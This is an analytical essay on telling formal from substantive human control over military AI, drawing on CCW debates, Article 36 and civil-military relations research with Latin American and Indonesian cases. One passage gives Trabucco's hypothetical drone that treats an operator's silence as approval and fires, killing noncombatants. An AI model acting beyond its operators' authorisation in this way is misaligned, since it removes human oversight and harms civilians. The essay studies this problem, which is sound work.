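# How to judge whether human control over military AI is substantive or merely formal

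## What separates formal control from substantive control?

Human control over military artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to direct, limit and stop the AI systems that armed forces use. These systems sift surveillance data, find and rank possible targets and, in some weapons, choose what to strike. Governments commonly promise that people will stay in control, and diplomats in Geneva have argued since 2014 about what that promise requires. Much of the difficulty is that people can have formal control without substantive control. Formal control is authority to direct, approve or stop a system that comes from rules, rank or a button, whether or not anyone can use it. Control is substantive when it affects what happens. Political scientists have found the same gap in armies that obey civilian governments only on paper. Their work on civilian control, in which civilian leaders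 rather than officers have the final say on policy and the use of force, offers ways to measure the gap.

Formal control can fall far short of substantive control. In a hypothetical case, an officer in a targeting cell must approve every target that an AI system proposes before a strike can go ahead. She has about eight seconds for each proposal and approves several hundred in a shift. Her screen shows a name, a score out of 100 and two buttons. She does not know which data produced the score, where the person is at that moment or who else is in the building, and nobody has told her how often the system has identified the wrong person at a given score.

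On paper the officer controls every strike. A NATO research team has drawn up a useful list of what she would need to control any of them in fact. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the British defence ministry's laboratory, sets out the team's six dimensions of human control: freedom to choose among courses of action, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system (including the rationale for its recommendations), and the ability to predict what it will do. The officer is free to choose and her reject button works, but she has almost none of the other four. The NATO team treats each dimension as a matter of degree, so a few more seconds or a line of explanation would improve her control a little but not necessarily make it substantive.

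The working test for substantive control is whether the outcome would have been different had the person, properly informed, decided differently. The person must actually have the information the decision depends on, or be able to get it in time, and the decision must then determine what happens. The power to change outcomes is not enough. An officer who rejected a random tenth of the names a system proposed for strikes would change a tenth of the outcomes, but she would be no more likely to reject the system's mistakes than its correct identifications.

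One way to apply the test is to change the facts about the target while keeping what the officer sees on her screen the same. In one version, the name on the screen belongs to a militia commander. In another, it belongs to a teacher with similar telephone records. An officer who knew the facts would approve the strike on the commander and refuse the one on the teacher. The officer with eight seconds sees a score of 87 both times and presses the same button, so the score determines whether each strike happens.

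Counting how often an officer refuses a target is a poor test of whether her control is substantive. An officer with enough time and a full file might approve all fifty targets she reviews because all fifty are valid, and her control would be substantive as long as she would have caught a bad one. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a study of the roles people play in automated decisions, Baum and Laux (2026) make a similar point about a supervisor who watches a process and deliberately leaves it alone. The supervisor changes nothing in that instance but would have corrected a defective output.

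Other writers propose a similar test. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, a review of the academic literature, hold that human choices must actually shape the outcome, so a diagnostic tool whose design stops a physician's correction from taking effect fails. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that control is meaningful only if it affects the system's behaviour. She therefore separates control from accountability, which others treat as part of it, because responsibility for an attack becomes an issue after the attack. The distinction matters for the officer, who could be held accountable by court martial for a strike she had no means of judging.

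### The chain of control

The officer is part of a longer chain of control, in which civilian leaders control the armed forces, commanders control operators, and operators control the system. Governments sometimes describe control as layered in this way. In an unofficial, machine-made transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the British delegate refers to how states control both their armed forces and the capabilities those forces use.

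Each link can be formal while the others are substantive. Suppose the defence minister bans strikes in the old town and at night, and the commander strictly enforces these limits and has the system shut off whenever the minister orders it. The upper links are substantive, because a different order from the minister would produce different strikes, but the link between officer and system is still formal. Now suppose the officer has half an hour for each name, a file of evidence and a telephone line to an analyst, but the minister signed a general authorisation two years ago and has heard nothing since about who counts as a target. Control over single strikes is then substantive, while civilian control over the campaign is merely formal. The commander's link can also be the only formal one, for instance when conscientious operators have widened the category of target among themselves without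 the commander's knowledge.

These variations also show that control is always control over something. The minister who can switch the system off controls whether and where strikes happen, but has no say in which names come up. Using the test therefore requires naming both a person and an outcome. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed early how often people leave out what is being controlled. One heading in its *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) reads "Meaningful Human Control over" followed by a blank, and the options for filling it include weapon systems, their critical functions and individual attacks.

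The company that supplies the system is outside the chain of command. Baum and Laux borrow a distinction from the European Union's AI Act between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. They place the deployer's whole cycle of planning, use and inspection within the longer period in which the provider is responsible for design and updates. The supplier can therefore have influence that doesn't appear in any order. If an update to the scoring software gives an 87 to people who scored 70 last week, the list of targets changes even if the minister, the commander and the officer all decide exactly as they did before.

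### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

The officer works with a decision-support system, software that finds, ranks or recommends and leaves a person to decide whether to act. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2025), uses a similar definition and reports that states remain divided over definitions after more than a decade of talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the Geneva experts are negotiating, provisionally defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon stays in the category even if a person has set the parameters of its targets beforehand.

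Discussions of the human role in such systems usually describe a person as in, on or out of the loop. A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until that person acts. A person on the loop watches the system run by itself and may step in. With a person out of the loop, the system acts without approval or supervision. Baum and Laux think that this spatial image hides a causal difference, so they define the terms by what would happen without the human. Someone is in the loop if the process could not produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces its decision by default but that person could still prevent, change or override it. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. On a well-known scale of automation, the two roles are one level apart. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if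 the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux see the step between these levels as a change in kind rather than one more increment.

The practical difference is what happens when the operator does nothing. A strike that needs approval does not happen, but one that the operator can only veto goes ahead. In a hypothetical case from Trabucco, a drone reports enemy forces in a vehicle that will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and asks for authority to strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. The drone appeared to be asking for approval, but its software treated the lack of a refusal as permission. Trabucco adds that it is not enough to look at the operator, because a campaign planner had earlier authorised the drone to strike by itself in remote areas.

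A person can be in the loop without having substantive control. Baum and Laux class a mandatory sign-off as being in the loop however routine it has become, so an officer with eight seconds to sign off is still in the loop. They say that a person in the right causal position also needs the capacity, information and authority to use that position.

Control can also be substantive when the commander cannot intervene after launch. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum to diplomats from the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, gives the example of a sensor-fused artillery shell such as the SMArt 155. A commander chooses the target area shortly before launch. The shell's sensors then search that area for, say, the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the shell strikes the first object that matches, which may be a tractor or a school bus. Article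 36 argued that a commander can still be expected to know what else is at risk if the area is small and fixed and the time short. A commander who learns that a school bus is due there can hold fire, so an informed decision does change the outcome. People exercise this kind of control before use, through design, testing, limits on place, time and target, and the decision to deploy. The argument depends on how well the commander knows the area, and it weakens if the area is larger or the weapon can search for hours.

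People may sometimes be able to control a weapon only in advance. Boardman and McNeish write that live supervision breaks down when an enemy jams communications, the weapon must respond faster than a person can, one operator has too many systems to watch, or the information exceeds what anyone can process. Singapore's delegate also raised the problem of speed in the United Nations transcript, citing air defence against threats that arrive within seconds. The International Committee of the Red Cross told the same meeting that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

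Writers use the terms for human control differently. Baum and Laux count limits set beforehand as a form of being on the loop, which they call anticipatory, but only if people can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits during the system's life. Other writers would call the same arrangement out of the loop. The label matters less than whether someone could have known enough, and acted early enough, to change the result.

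### "Meaningful" and "nominal" human control

Article 36 argued in *Killer Robots* (2013) that a bare promise of human control excludes very little, because some human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. The paper, published in April, responded to a promise that Lord Astor, a British defence minister, had made to the House of Lords in March that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. According to a doctrine note his own ministry had issued in 2011, it was "only a small technical step" from an unmanned aircraft that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensor data, and this could be entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. *Killer Robots* called on the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

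Article 36 named three requirements. Those who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information, including why the system has suggested a particular object as a target. An operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and execute the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The officer in the targeting cell takes a positive action and may well be accountable for the outcome, but she lacks the information. The memorandum for diplomats later that year described a similar case, a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on. Article 36 (2015) made the same point to British readers, saying that control has to be more than pressing a button "when instructed by a computer".

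The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. Delegations from 87 countries attended the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, meaningful human control emerged as a major theme, and Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly favoured human control over individual attacks. Philosophers later built a fuller theory on the phrase, which requires a system's behaviour to track human reasons and trace back to a responsible person.

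The phrase "meaningful human control" has also met steady resistance. In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, cites the American objection that a focus on control would "obscure rather than clarify" the real problems and that no single level of human judgement suits every context. Zamani finds the phrase more useful as a framework for legal review and design than as a battlefield standard. Trabucco argues that the law of armed conflict already demands the information such control requires, and that making a human action compulsory gives up the speed that makes autonomy worth having. Her point about speed is fair, but it does not show that a person who gives up the action keeps control. She looks for control earlier, in design and planning.

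"Nominal" came into the Geneva talks as a term for the opposite of substantive control. The State of Palestine argued in a working paper for the expert group that a "nominal human input" after activation does not amount to human intervention. *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere* (Moyes and Sohrabi, 2023) lists Palestine among the few states that brought new papers to the March 2023 session. If nominal input is not intervention, a system that needs only an empty keypress before it strikes could count as an autonomous weapon, whatever its makers call it.

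In a statement to the group's first session of 2024, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy warned that without clearer requirements states might resort to "nominal human control" (GCSP, 2024). The centre linked the danger to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. By then the term had a fairly settled meaning. Boardman and McNeish describe it as the risk that people are present mainly to satisfy a policy or to absorb the blame, with so little time, understanding or influence that their control is an illusion.

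The expert group's draft of December 2025 refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and uses neither "formal" nor "substantive". In the 2026 United Nations transcript, delegates discuss a new version, "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the older wording could suggest continuous human control over a system in operation. Bangladesh asked for clarification of a passage that would let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", so that human involvement could not become "merely remote or procedural".

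## In which decisions must civilians have the last word?

Scholars have studied civilian leaders' control of the armed forces for much longer than the lower links in the chain of control. Much of the modern debate starts from *The Soldier and the State* (1957) by the American political scientist Samuel Huntington, who described two kinds of control. Under subjective control, one civilian group, such as a party or a social class, increases its power over the officers and draws them into its politics. Under objective control, civilians leave officers free to run their own profession, and in return the officers stay out of politics. Huntington preferred objective control because it does not depend on which civilian group holds power and it lets an army become good at its job.

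But an army with wide autonomy is not obviously under civilian control. The historian Richard Kohn pointed out in *An Essay on Civilian Control of the Military* (1997) that the more autonomy an army has, the less control civilians exercise over military affairs. Autonomy might keep officers out of politics and still leave the government with little say over its own army. Huntington's explanation also borders on tautology, as Kuehn notes in *Institutionalising Civilian Control of the Military in New Democracies* (2016). If a professional officer is by definition one who stays out of politics, professionalism cannot explain why some officers stay out and others do not.

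### Why the absence of a coup proves little

Many researchers avoided the problem by treating civilians as in control if officers had not seized power. Coups are easy to date and count, which suits statistical work. Croissant, Kuehn and colleagues (2010) objected in *Beyond the fallacy of coup-ism* that this leaves out the many other ways officers can stop elected leaders from making decisions and getting them carried out. An army that already gets what it wants has no more reason to stage a coup than one that obeys.

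Suppose a defence minister drops a plan to cut the officer corps after the chief of staff mentions that the garrison in the capital is restless. There is no coup, so a researcher counting coups would record another year of civilian control. Kohn thought that even a hint like this, if unpunished, intimidates officials and keeps them from using their authority. He also observed that coups had become rarer by the late 1990s, whereas a decade earlier military regimes had ruled at least seventy countries. As coups become rarer, the absence of one becomes weaker evidence that civilians control the military in any particular country.

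In 1987, after three decades of military rule, South Korea held its first democratic presidential election since the 1960s. According to Kuehn, the armed forces kept considerable institutional privileges through the transition and well into the democratic period, and civilians gained effective control only after long and often confrontational reforms.

Croissant and colleagues defined civilian control as a situation in which civilians alone "have the authority to decide on national politics and their implementation" (quoted in Voelkel and Chambers 2010). Civilians may delegate decisions to the military, which has no decision-making power beyond what they delegate. Civilians also decide where making a policy ends and carrying it out begins. Kuehn's later version adds that civilians must be able to take back the powers they have delegated and oversee how the military uses them.

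On this definition, a government can leave many decisions to its officers without losing control. Suppose that in two countries the general staff chooses which colonels become generals. In one, the minister reads the list each year and could take over the decision next month. In the other, the staff would ignore a minister who tried. Only the first government controls promotions, and its minister is like the supervisor who watches an automated process and deliberately leaves it alone. The definition also makes control harder to observe, because the two countries look the same until a minister tries to intervene.

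### The five areas

Work on the Soviet Union had already shown that military influence varies by type of issue. The Soviet system went six decades without a military takeover, although most Western scholars assumed that the army and the Communist Party had opposing interests. In *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority*, Colton (1979) classified officers' participation in politics by the scope of the issue, from the army's internal affairs to questions affecting all of society, and by the means they used, from official prerogative and expert advice to bargaining and force.

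Trinkunas (1999), writing about Asia's emerging democracies, shifted the question from influence to jurisdiction. He argued that civilian control exists when government officials have ultimate jurisdiction over military activities, and that it is greatest when soldiers do only what is linked to preparing for war. Croissant and Kuehn's *Patterns of civilian control of the military in East Asia's new democracies* then compared five countries across three areas of decisions. The 2010 article by Croissant and colleagues divided decisions into five areas, and *Civil-Military Relations* (Bruneau and Croissant, 2019) set out what belongs in each.

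Elite recruitment covers the rules and processes by which people gain political office. Egypt's army intervened by force in 2013, when it removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. An army can also intervene without force, for example by holding reserved seats in parliament or a veto over candidates.

Public policy covers all national policies except internal security and narrowly defined defence, from setting the agenda to carrying out what the government adopts. Officers often gain influence over it through the military's economic interests. An army that owns factories has a stake in tax, trade and labour law. Egypt's army, for example, controls a vast business complex with wide influence on the economy.

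Internal security includes counterinsurgency, counterterrorism, domestic intelligence, ordinary policing and border control. Germany's constitution bars its armed forces from supporting the police in peacetime, whereas in Mexico soldiers have replaced the police in operations against drug trafficking and street crime. Whether Mexico's use of soldiers shows a loss of civilian control depends on who sent them and whether that person could order them back to barracks.

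National defence includes security doctrine, the deployment of troops abroad and the conduct of war. In 1951 General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, kept publicly disagreeing with American policy and strategy. President Truman dismissed him, making clear that the civilian president had the last word.

Military organisation is the area closest to the officers. Bruneau and Croissant divide it into "hardware", the army's institutional, financial and technological resources, and "software", such as doctrine, education and the selection of personnel. When the American Defense Department and armed services would not reform themselves, Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which changed how the military makes decisions and educates its officers. In *Conceptualizing Extra-Institutional Control of the Military*, a study of Israel, Levy and Michael (2017) count the choice of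 weapons systems, which now includes AI, officers' promotions and even the army's internal culture among the military matters with political implications.

The areas sometimes overlap. A campaign against insurgents near a border is a matter of internal security until the troops cross it, and a new weapon can change what kinds of war a government is able to fight. Judging each area separately still prevents a good result in one from hiding a bad result in another. Bruneau and Croissant say a state has full civilian control only if civilians have uncontested decision power in all five areas. At the other extreme are states where officers dominate all five.

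### Grading control in each area

Kuehn sets two requirements for civilian control. First, civilians need institutions that give them authority and oversight. Authority includes the right to propose and pass defence laws, and ministries and committees that are led by civilians and have real decision power. Oversight requires auditors, legislators and courts that can find out what the army did and punish what Peter Feaver calls shirking, a term from his analysis of officers as agents of civilian principals. Second, the army must have no prerogatives, meaning areas where it has the right to act without outside authorisation or review. Alfred Stepan had earlier made prerogatives one of his two dimensions of military power, alongside contestation.

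These conditions can be used to grade civilian control in each area as high, medium or low. Control is high if civilians decide through working institutions and the army has no prerogatives in that area. It is low if the army decides and civilians cannot reverse the decision. It is medium if authority is divided, for instance when a parliament votes on the defence budget but cannot audit how the army spends it.

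Kuehn and several co-authors graded civilian control as high, medium or low in a comparison of 28 newer democracies. They did not treat authority as institutionalised if it rested on personal rapport between political leaders and the generals. This rule seems reasonable because a president whom the generals trust may get his way, but perhaps only while he asks for things they can accept, and his successor may get nothing.

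By 2010, according to Kuehn, a considerable number of new democracies had gone a long way towards civilian control, among them Poland, Hungary, Spain, Portugal, Argentina and Uruguay. In most of the new democracies of Asia, Africa and Latin America, however, either civilians controlled only certain matters while the army still dominated defence and military policy, or the government was effectively under the army's tutelage. Bruneau and Croissant use "tutelage" to mean that the government is subordinate to an army that retains the right to step in whenever it perceives a crisis.

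Kuehn attributes such differences to a series of power struggles. Each reform threatens a privilege, and the outcome depends on how much each side cares about that privilege and how well it can withstand a conflict. *Breaking with the past?* (Croissant, Kuehn and Lorenz, 2012) gives more weight to civilian skill. In its account, civilians in Taiwan and South Korea set priorities and timed their moves well, while Thailand's civilians overestimated their power and provoked the army into intervening. Philippine governments formed a symbiotic relationship with the military elite that helped them survive in office but also protected the army's institutional interests. A researcher who asked only whether those governments survived would miss the second effect.

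Kühn and Croissant's *Routes to reform* (2023) has since applied a framework with several dimensions to all "third wave" democracies, those that emerged from the mid-1970s onwards.

### Indonesia, area by area

Indonesia's armed forces were the main support of President Suharto's dictatorship, which lasted from 1966 to 1998. They have not seized power since. Indonesia's record across the five areas is mixed, although a count of coups alone would put it alongside South Korea.

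Civilian control is strongest in elite recruitment. Voters choose the president and the legislature, and the seats that Suharto's system reserved for officers disappeared in 2004. Bruneau and Croissant note that former officers have founded or joined parties and won provincial and national office, which they see as a possible gain in the military's political influence. It may be one, but voters can still reject these candidates, so the army is not choosing the country's rulers. On the criteria above, control in this area is high or close to it.

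A medium grade for Indonesia in public policy seems fair. Elected politicians pass the laws, but the army still has economic and political influence. Bruneau and Croissant place Indonesia with Egypt among the countries whose soldiers organised their own business complexes after the Second World War. Income from outside the state budget gives officers interests to defend and makes them less dependent on the politicians who are supposed to control them.

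Control over internal security also looks divided. Indonesia has faced terrorism and insurgency at home, and its navy works largely as a heavily armed coast guard. Aditya Gunawan's chapter in the volume edited by Bruneau and Croissant describes the military's growing assertiveness on missions outside defence. Civilian control remains intact if soldiers take on these missions because ministers ask them to, but the word "assertiveness" suggests that some of the push comes from the soldiers.

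National defence and military organisation are the weakest areas. Mietzner, in *Democracy and Military Oversight in Crisis*, calls the attempt to put Indonesia's defence ministry under civilians a failure. In 2019 the new minister, Prabowo Subianto, surprised legislators by telling them that the defence budget was a state secret. When they reminded him that ministers commonly discussed the budget in such meetings, he agreed to disclose it to them, but not to the press or the public. Prabowo was a retired officer with a large patronage network among serving officers, so his ministry hardly met Kuehn's criteria, which require civilians in command of ministries and no undue influence from active or retired military personnel. The legislators did get their figures, so some oversight remained.

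Senior appointments show why the rule about personal rapport matters. In 2011 Indonesia's President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, himself a former general, made his brother-in-law chief of the army. World Politics Review's *Indonesia’s Personalized Civil-Military Relations* linked the appointment to a wider trend in which political leaders kept personal control of the security apparatus but avoided pushing for democratic civilian control. The appointment looked like civilian control because an elected president made it, and it may have given Yudhoyono a loyal army chief, but it gave his successors no power over officers outside their own families.

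Reformers have found these arrangements hard to change, and civilian institutions have been part of the obstacle. *Principals, Partners and Pawns* (Lorenz, 2015) studies the Indonesian civil society groups that campaigned for military reform. When their proposals went against the interests of civilian institutions and the armed forces resisted strongly, the groups succeeded only through large demonstrations and continuous public pressure. *Presidential strategies and civilian control of the military in Indonesia* (Safitri, 2026) describes democratic governance there as negotiated rather than consolidated, and as shaped as much by elite calculation as by institutional design. Prabowo became president in 2024. Under the definition, he is now the civilian who should have the last word, but his career makes it hard to separate the army's preferences from the government's.

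### Does control make an army any good?

One complaint about this approach is that it measures only half of what matters. Bruneau and Croissant argue that a society spends heavily on armed forces because it expects security in return, so an army that obeys perfectly but cannot do its job does not provide what the society pays for. They define military effectiveness as the ability to achieve the outcomes political leaders want from military missions. Success is often hard to see. During the Cold War, for example, the best sign that deterrence worked was that the two sides did not fight each other directly. They therefore judge an army largely by its preparation, asking whether the state has a long-term defence plan, structures to carry it out and enough resources.

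The evidence is mixed on whether civilian control makes armies less effective. In work that Bruneau and Croissant review, Risa Brooks found that Arab rulers weakened their armies by rigidly centralising command and altering the chain of command for political reasons. Research on "coup-proofing", measures rulers take to make a coup harder, likewise finds that it hurts performance in battle and against insurgents. But Barry Posen and Deborah Avant argue that armies resist necessary innovation unless civilians push them. Bruneau and Florina Matei conclude that general direction and oversight from the top improve effectiveness, although too much interference can harm it.

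Much of this disagreement is about the means of control. A ruler who shuffles commanders so that none can build a following guards against a coup but can make the army worse at fighting, without giving civilians a better grasp of defence policy. A parliament that reads the plans and audits the spending exercises a different kind of control. The five areas show who decides but not whether the decisions are wise, so an assessor needs to examine effectiveness separately.

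Sven Gareis, in the volume edited by Bruneau and Croissant, finds that political primacy over Germany's armed forces is unchallenged, but that the forces have severe deficits in effectiveness. Politicians and the public tolerated the deficits because immediate threats to German territory had largely disappeared. In 2019 Gareis thought this would most probably not change in the foreseeable future. Three years later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Germany set up a special fund of 100 billion euros for its armed forces. Money takes time to improve an army, but the change shows that civilians had chosen the earlier neglect and could reverse that choice.

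### Who prevails in an old democracy?

Kohn's essay poses a harder problem for the five areas. He thought that a new democracy must make sure its army will not attempt a coup or defy the government, while in a mature one, where nobody expects a coup, the test is whether civilians can exercise supremacy in making military policy. Kohn called civilian control a process rather than a fact, and proposed measuring it by the relative influence of civilians and officers on decisions about war, security and military affairs.

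Croissant and colleagues built their concept for emerging democracies, and a country like the United States would do well in every area it covers. Thomas-Durell Young, who wrote the American chapter for Bruneau and Croissant, holds that civilian control is not an issue there because of robust institutions dating back to the founding of the republic. Yet by Kohn's account, the balance shifted toward the military under those same institutions, although the rules about who decides had not changed. During Bill Clinton's first three years as president, his avoidance of military service in the Vietnam War and his unfamiliarity with military affairs weakened him in dealings with the armed forces. General Colin Powell, the country's top officer when Clinton took office, had political skill and the prestige of victory in the Gulf War.

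Civilians can also give influence away. *Erosion by Deference* (2021) examines the growing reliance on the military in American policymaking, which became especially strong in Donald Trump's first administration. Trump's initial appointees included retired generals James Mattis as secretary of defense and John Kelly as secretary of homeland security, and retired lieutenant general Michael Flynn as national security adviser. Because an elected president chose all three, an assessor who checked only who had the authority to appoint them would find nothing wrong.

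Michael Desch proposed a more direct test in *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999), which is to look at who prevails when civilians and officers want different things. The test works well for Truman and MacArthur. It is harder to use on most decisions, because politicians and generals usually appear on both sides. An assessor also learns little when civilians and officers agree, since the generals may have persuaded the president, or the president may have dropped an idea he knew they would oppose.

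Officers can also get their way before anyone disagrees. Suppose a president asks the general staff for three plans and receives one that is reckless, one that is useless and one that the staff wants. He picks the third. He had the authority to decide and nobody defied him, but the staff had largely settled the outcome when it drew up the list. Levy and Michael's standard would not count this as effective civilian control, because it requires the limits on the military to follow objectives that politicians have shaped autonomously. To apply it, an assessor has to trace particular decisions back to the people who wrote the options and ask whether the president could have obtained a fourth option.

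## What do military privileges and resistance reveal about control?

A president who always picks from his general staff's list never meets resistance, so anyone who looked only for open disputes would think he had complete control. In *Rethinking Military Politics* (1988), the political scientist Alfred Stepan dealt with this problem by measuring an army's privileges separately from its resistance. He wanted to know how much power soldiers had kept in Argentina, Uruguay and Brazil, where elected governments had recently replaced military ones.

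Stepan called military privileges "prerogatives" and military resistance "contestation". Prerogatives could concern the army's own affairs, other work of the state or political life, and he counted them whether or not anyone challenged them. He looked for contestation in officers' disputes with new governments over prosecutions for abuses under military rule, changes to the armed forces' mission and structure, and the defence budget.

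### Grading the prerogatives

Stepan listed eleven military prerogatives. Ormsby (1998), in *Chile*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, applied them to Chile in 1988, when General Augusto Pinochet still ruled, and in 1998, after eight years of elected presidents. Ormsby graded a prerogative as low if civilians controlled the area, high if the military had more control than civilians, and moderate if both had influence. All eleven were high in 1988. By 1998 four were still high and the rest were moderate.

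| Area | Low prerogative | High prerogative | Chile, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional role | Soldiers act only on the orders of the proper civilian official, within the law | The constitution gives the military primary responsibility for internal order and wide freedom to decide when and how to act | High |
| Chief executive | The president is commander in chief | Service commanders control the forces in fact | Moderate |
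| Coordination of defence | A cabinet-level official does it, with a staff that includes many civil servants | Service chiefs do it under weak supervision | Moderate |
| Cabinet | Active-duty officers generally have no seats | Active-duty officers may serve as ministers | High |
| Legislature | It monitors budgets, force structure and new weapons | It only approves or rejects the executive's budget | High |
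| Civil servants and political appointees | Well-informed civilians help to design and carry out defence policy | Officers fill almost all the top defence posts | Moderate |
| Intelligence | Civilians run the agencies, and strong civilian boards review them | Generals run both intelligence gathering and operations, without independent review | Moderate |
| Police | A nonmilitary ministry controls them | The military commands them, and most local chiefs are soldiers | Moderate |
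| Promotions | The legislature approves the promotion law, and the executive chooses fairly freely for top posts | Each service sends a list that tightly limits the executive's choice | High |
| State enterprises | Officers head them only in exceptional cases | Officers control the key ones | Moderate |
| Legal system | Civil courts try soldiers for everything except narrow disciplinary offences | Military courts and security laws reach far into civilian life | Moderate |

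Chile's defence budget shows that a prerogative is different from a benefit. A law left by Pinochet barred elected governments from cutting defence spending below its 1989 level and gave the armed forces a tenth of the state copper company's profits, with a guaranteed minimum of 180 million dollars a year. The military's share of the federal budget still fell, from 11.34 per cent in 1989 to 8.65 per cent in 1995, because the economy was strong. Ormsby kept the prerogative's grade at high, which seems right because Congress had not gained the power to lower the minimum.

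A military can also hold a prerogative without using it. Pinochet's officers could have run Chile's economy themselves, but they knew they lacked the expertise and left it to economists trained at the University of Chicago. Ormsby nonetheless graded their power over state enterprises in 1988 as high. The officers had delegated the work and could have taken it back.

The grades depend on some debatable judgements. In 1998 President Eduardo Frei could choose Pinochet's successor as army commander, but only from five generals whom Pinochet had picked. Ormsby counts this as a gain for the president when grading the military's relationship to the chief executive, but as a sign of military power when grading promotions.

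*Military Autonomy and Emerging Democracies in South America* (Pion-Berlin, 1992) sets out a finer scale for the military's autonomy over senior appointments. Autonomy is high if the military draws up its own lists and the president merely ratifies them. It is lower if the president chooses among two or more nominees and the senate confirms the choice, and lower still if the president can reject the military's nominees or propose his own.

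Pion-Berlin graded military autonomy in twelve areas of decision in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Peru and Uruguay, because he expected an army to be strong in some and weak in others. He also distinguished between wanting autonomy to protect professional work from political meddling and wanting it to take decisions away from the government. An academy that resents a minister's interference in its syllabus is less worrying than a general who decides which protests count as subversion, though Pion-Berlin warned that officers and politicians constantly dispute where professional matters end.

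### Why quiet relations can mislead

Stepan combined the two dimensions into four situations and named each one.

| | Low prerogatives | High prerogatives |
|---|---|---|
| **Low contestation** | Civilian control | Unequal civilian accommodation |
| **High contestation** | Near-untenable position for military leaders | Near-untenable position for democratic leaders |

An army with few privileges that fights the government over them is in a weak position, and its leaders may not last. If the army has many privileges and fights to keep them, the elected leaders are in danger. "Unequal civilian accommodation," in which the army keeps its privileges without conflict because the government does not try to take them away, is harder to spot.

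Brazil was Stepan's main example. The generals who ruled from 1964 strengthened the intelligence services to secure their own power, then found that those services threatened them. They looked for civilian allies against the intelligence community, which helped open the way to elected government, so the army left power largely on its own terms. Under José Sarney, the first civilian president after military rule, six military officers had ministerial rank and there was no civilian defence minister. A 1979 amnesty protected officers from prosecution for abuses. Sarney did not press them on these matters, so they had little reason to resist him.

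A 1991 scandal suggests how secure Brazil's officers felt. Brazilian media reported that the army was about to buy roughly $80 million worth of uniforms without following proper procedures, and rumours spread that the army minister, General Carlos Tinoco, might lose his post. Tinoco did not threaten a coup, but he publicly warned that military ministers, unlike civilian ones, were not easily ousted.

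Argentina's military resisted civilian control much more openly. The armed forces had lost the Falklands War in 1982 and could not dictate terms. President Raúl Alfonsín, elected in 1983, had the former military rulers tried and cut defence spending. *Civil-Military Relations And Argentine Democracy*, an article written while he was in office, describes his attempt to change the army's doctrine so that officers would accept Western professional norms and respect democracy. It rates his government above its predecessors but is cautious about the outcome. Officers rebelled three times during his presidency, and after the first uprising Congress passed a law that shielded most lower-ranking officers from prosecution.

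Argentina's officers rebelled in the late 1980s partly because civilians were taking away privileges that Brazil's officers still enjoyed. Judged by the number of rebellions, civilian control would have looked much stronger in Brazil. The Argentine rebellions did real harm and won concessions, so they were hardly a sign of health, but they showed where civilians had tried to use their authority and what happened when they did. Brazil had seen few such tests, so its calm was weak evidence of who would have won.

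Relations between a government and its army may be calm because the government fears the army, needs its support against rivals, or simply agrees with it. Pion-Berlin cautioned against treating every military demand as a step towards a coup. Many South American officers thought that governing had damaged their institutions, and they preferred a respected place within democracy to returning to power. This preference makes a coup less likely, but it does not give civilians back any decision that the officers have kept.

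### Losing control without a coup

Officers in long-established democracies rarely have privileges as large as Pinochet's, but they can still resist. Risa Brooks has described how they may appeal to the public, threaten to resign, cultivate allies in the legislature, back candidates for office, or quietly steer politicians' attention towards an issue.

These tactics are often hard to tell from honest advice. In September 2009, while President Barack Obama was still reviewing his strategy in Afghanistan, the *Washington Post* published a leaked assessment by the American commander there, General Stanley McChrystal, who warned that the mission would probably fail without more troops. In December Obama announced that he would send 30,000 more. The assessment may have persuaded him, or its publication may have made refusal too politically damaging. It was proper advice while it remained classified,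 but publishing it put pressure on Obama, whoever leaked it.

American officers have a norm of being "apolitical" in such situations. Fissell (2026), in *Boundaries*, argues that this norm helps senior officers little, because nearly every issue they face involves political judgement. A general who recommends a troop number is also recommending how much a war is worth. The norm rules out campaigning for a candidate, but it doesn't settle whether he should answer frankly when a senator asks if the president's plan will work.

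Beliakova (2021), in *Erosion of Civilian Control in Democracies*, describes three ways civilian control weakens. In competition, the military acts as the government's political rival. In insubordination, it refuses to follow the government's directions. In deference, civilians leave policy to the officers. Competition and insubordination are recognisable as challenges to civilian control, but deference produces no conflict because the politicians give the power away.

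Beliakova tested whether conditions that lead to coups in autocracies do a different kind of damage in democracies. Her statistical comparison found that internal conflict does not lead to coups in democracies but does increase the military's involvement in government. Officers may have pushed their way in or ministers may have invited them, and a government would need to respond differently to each. She then used a case study of Russia's First Chechen War to trace the causes.

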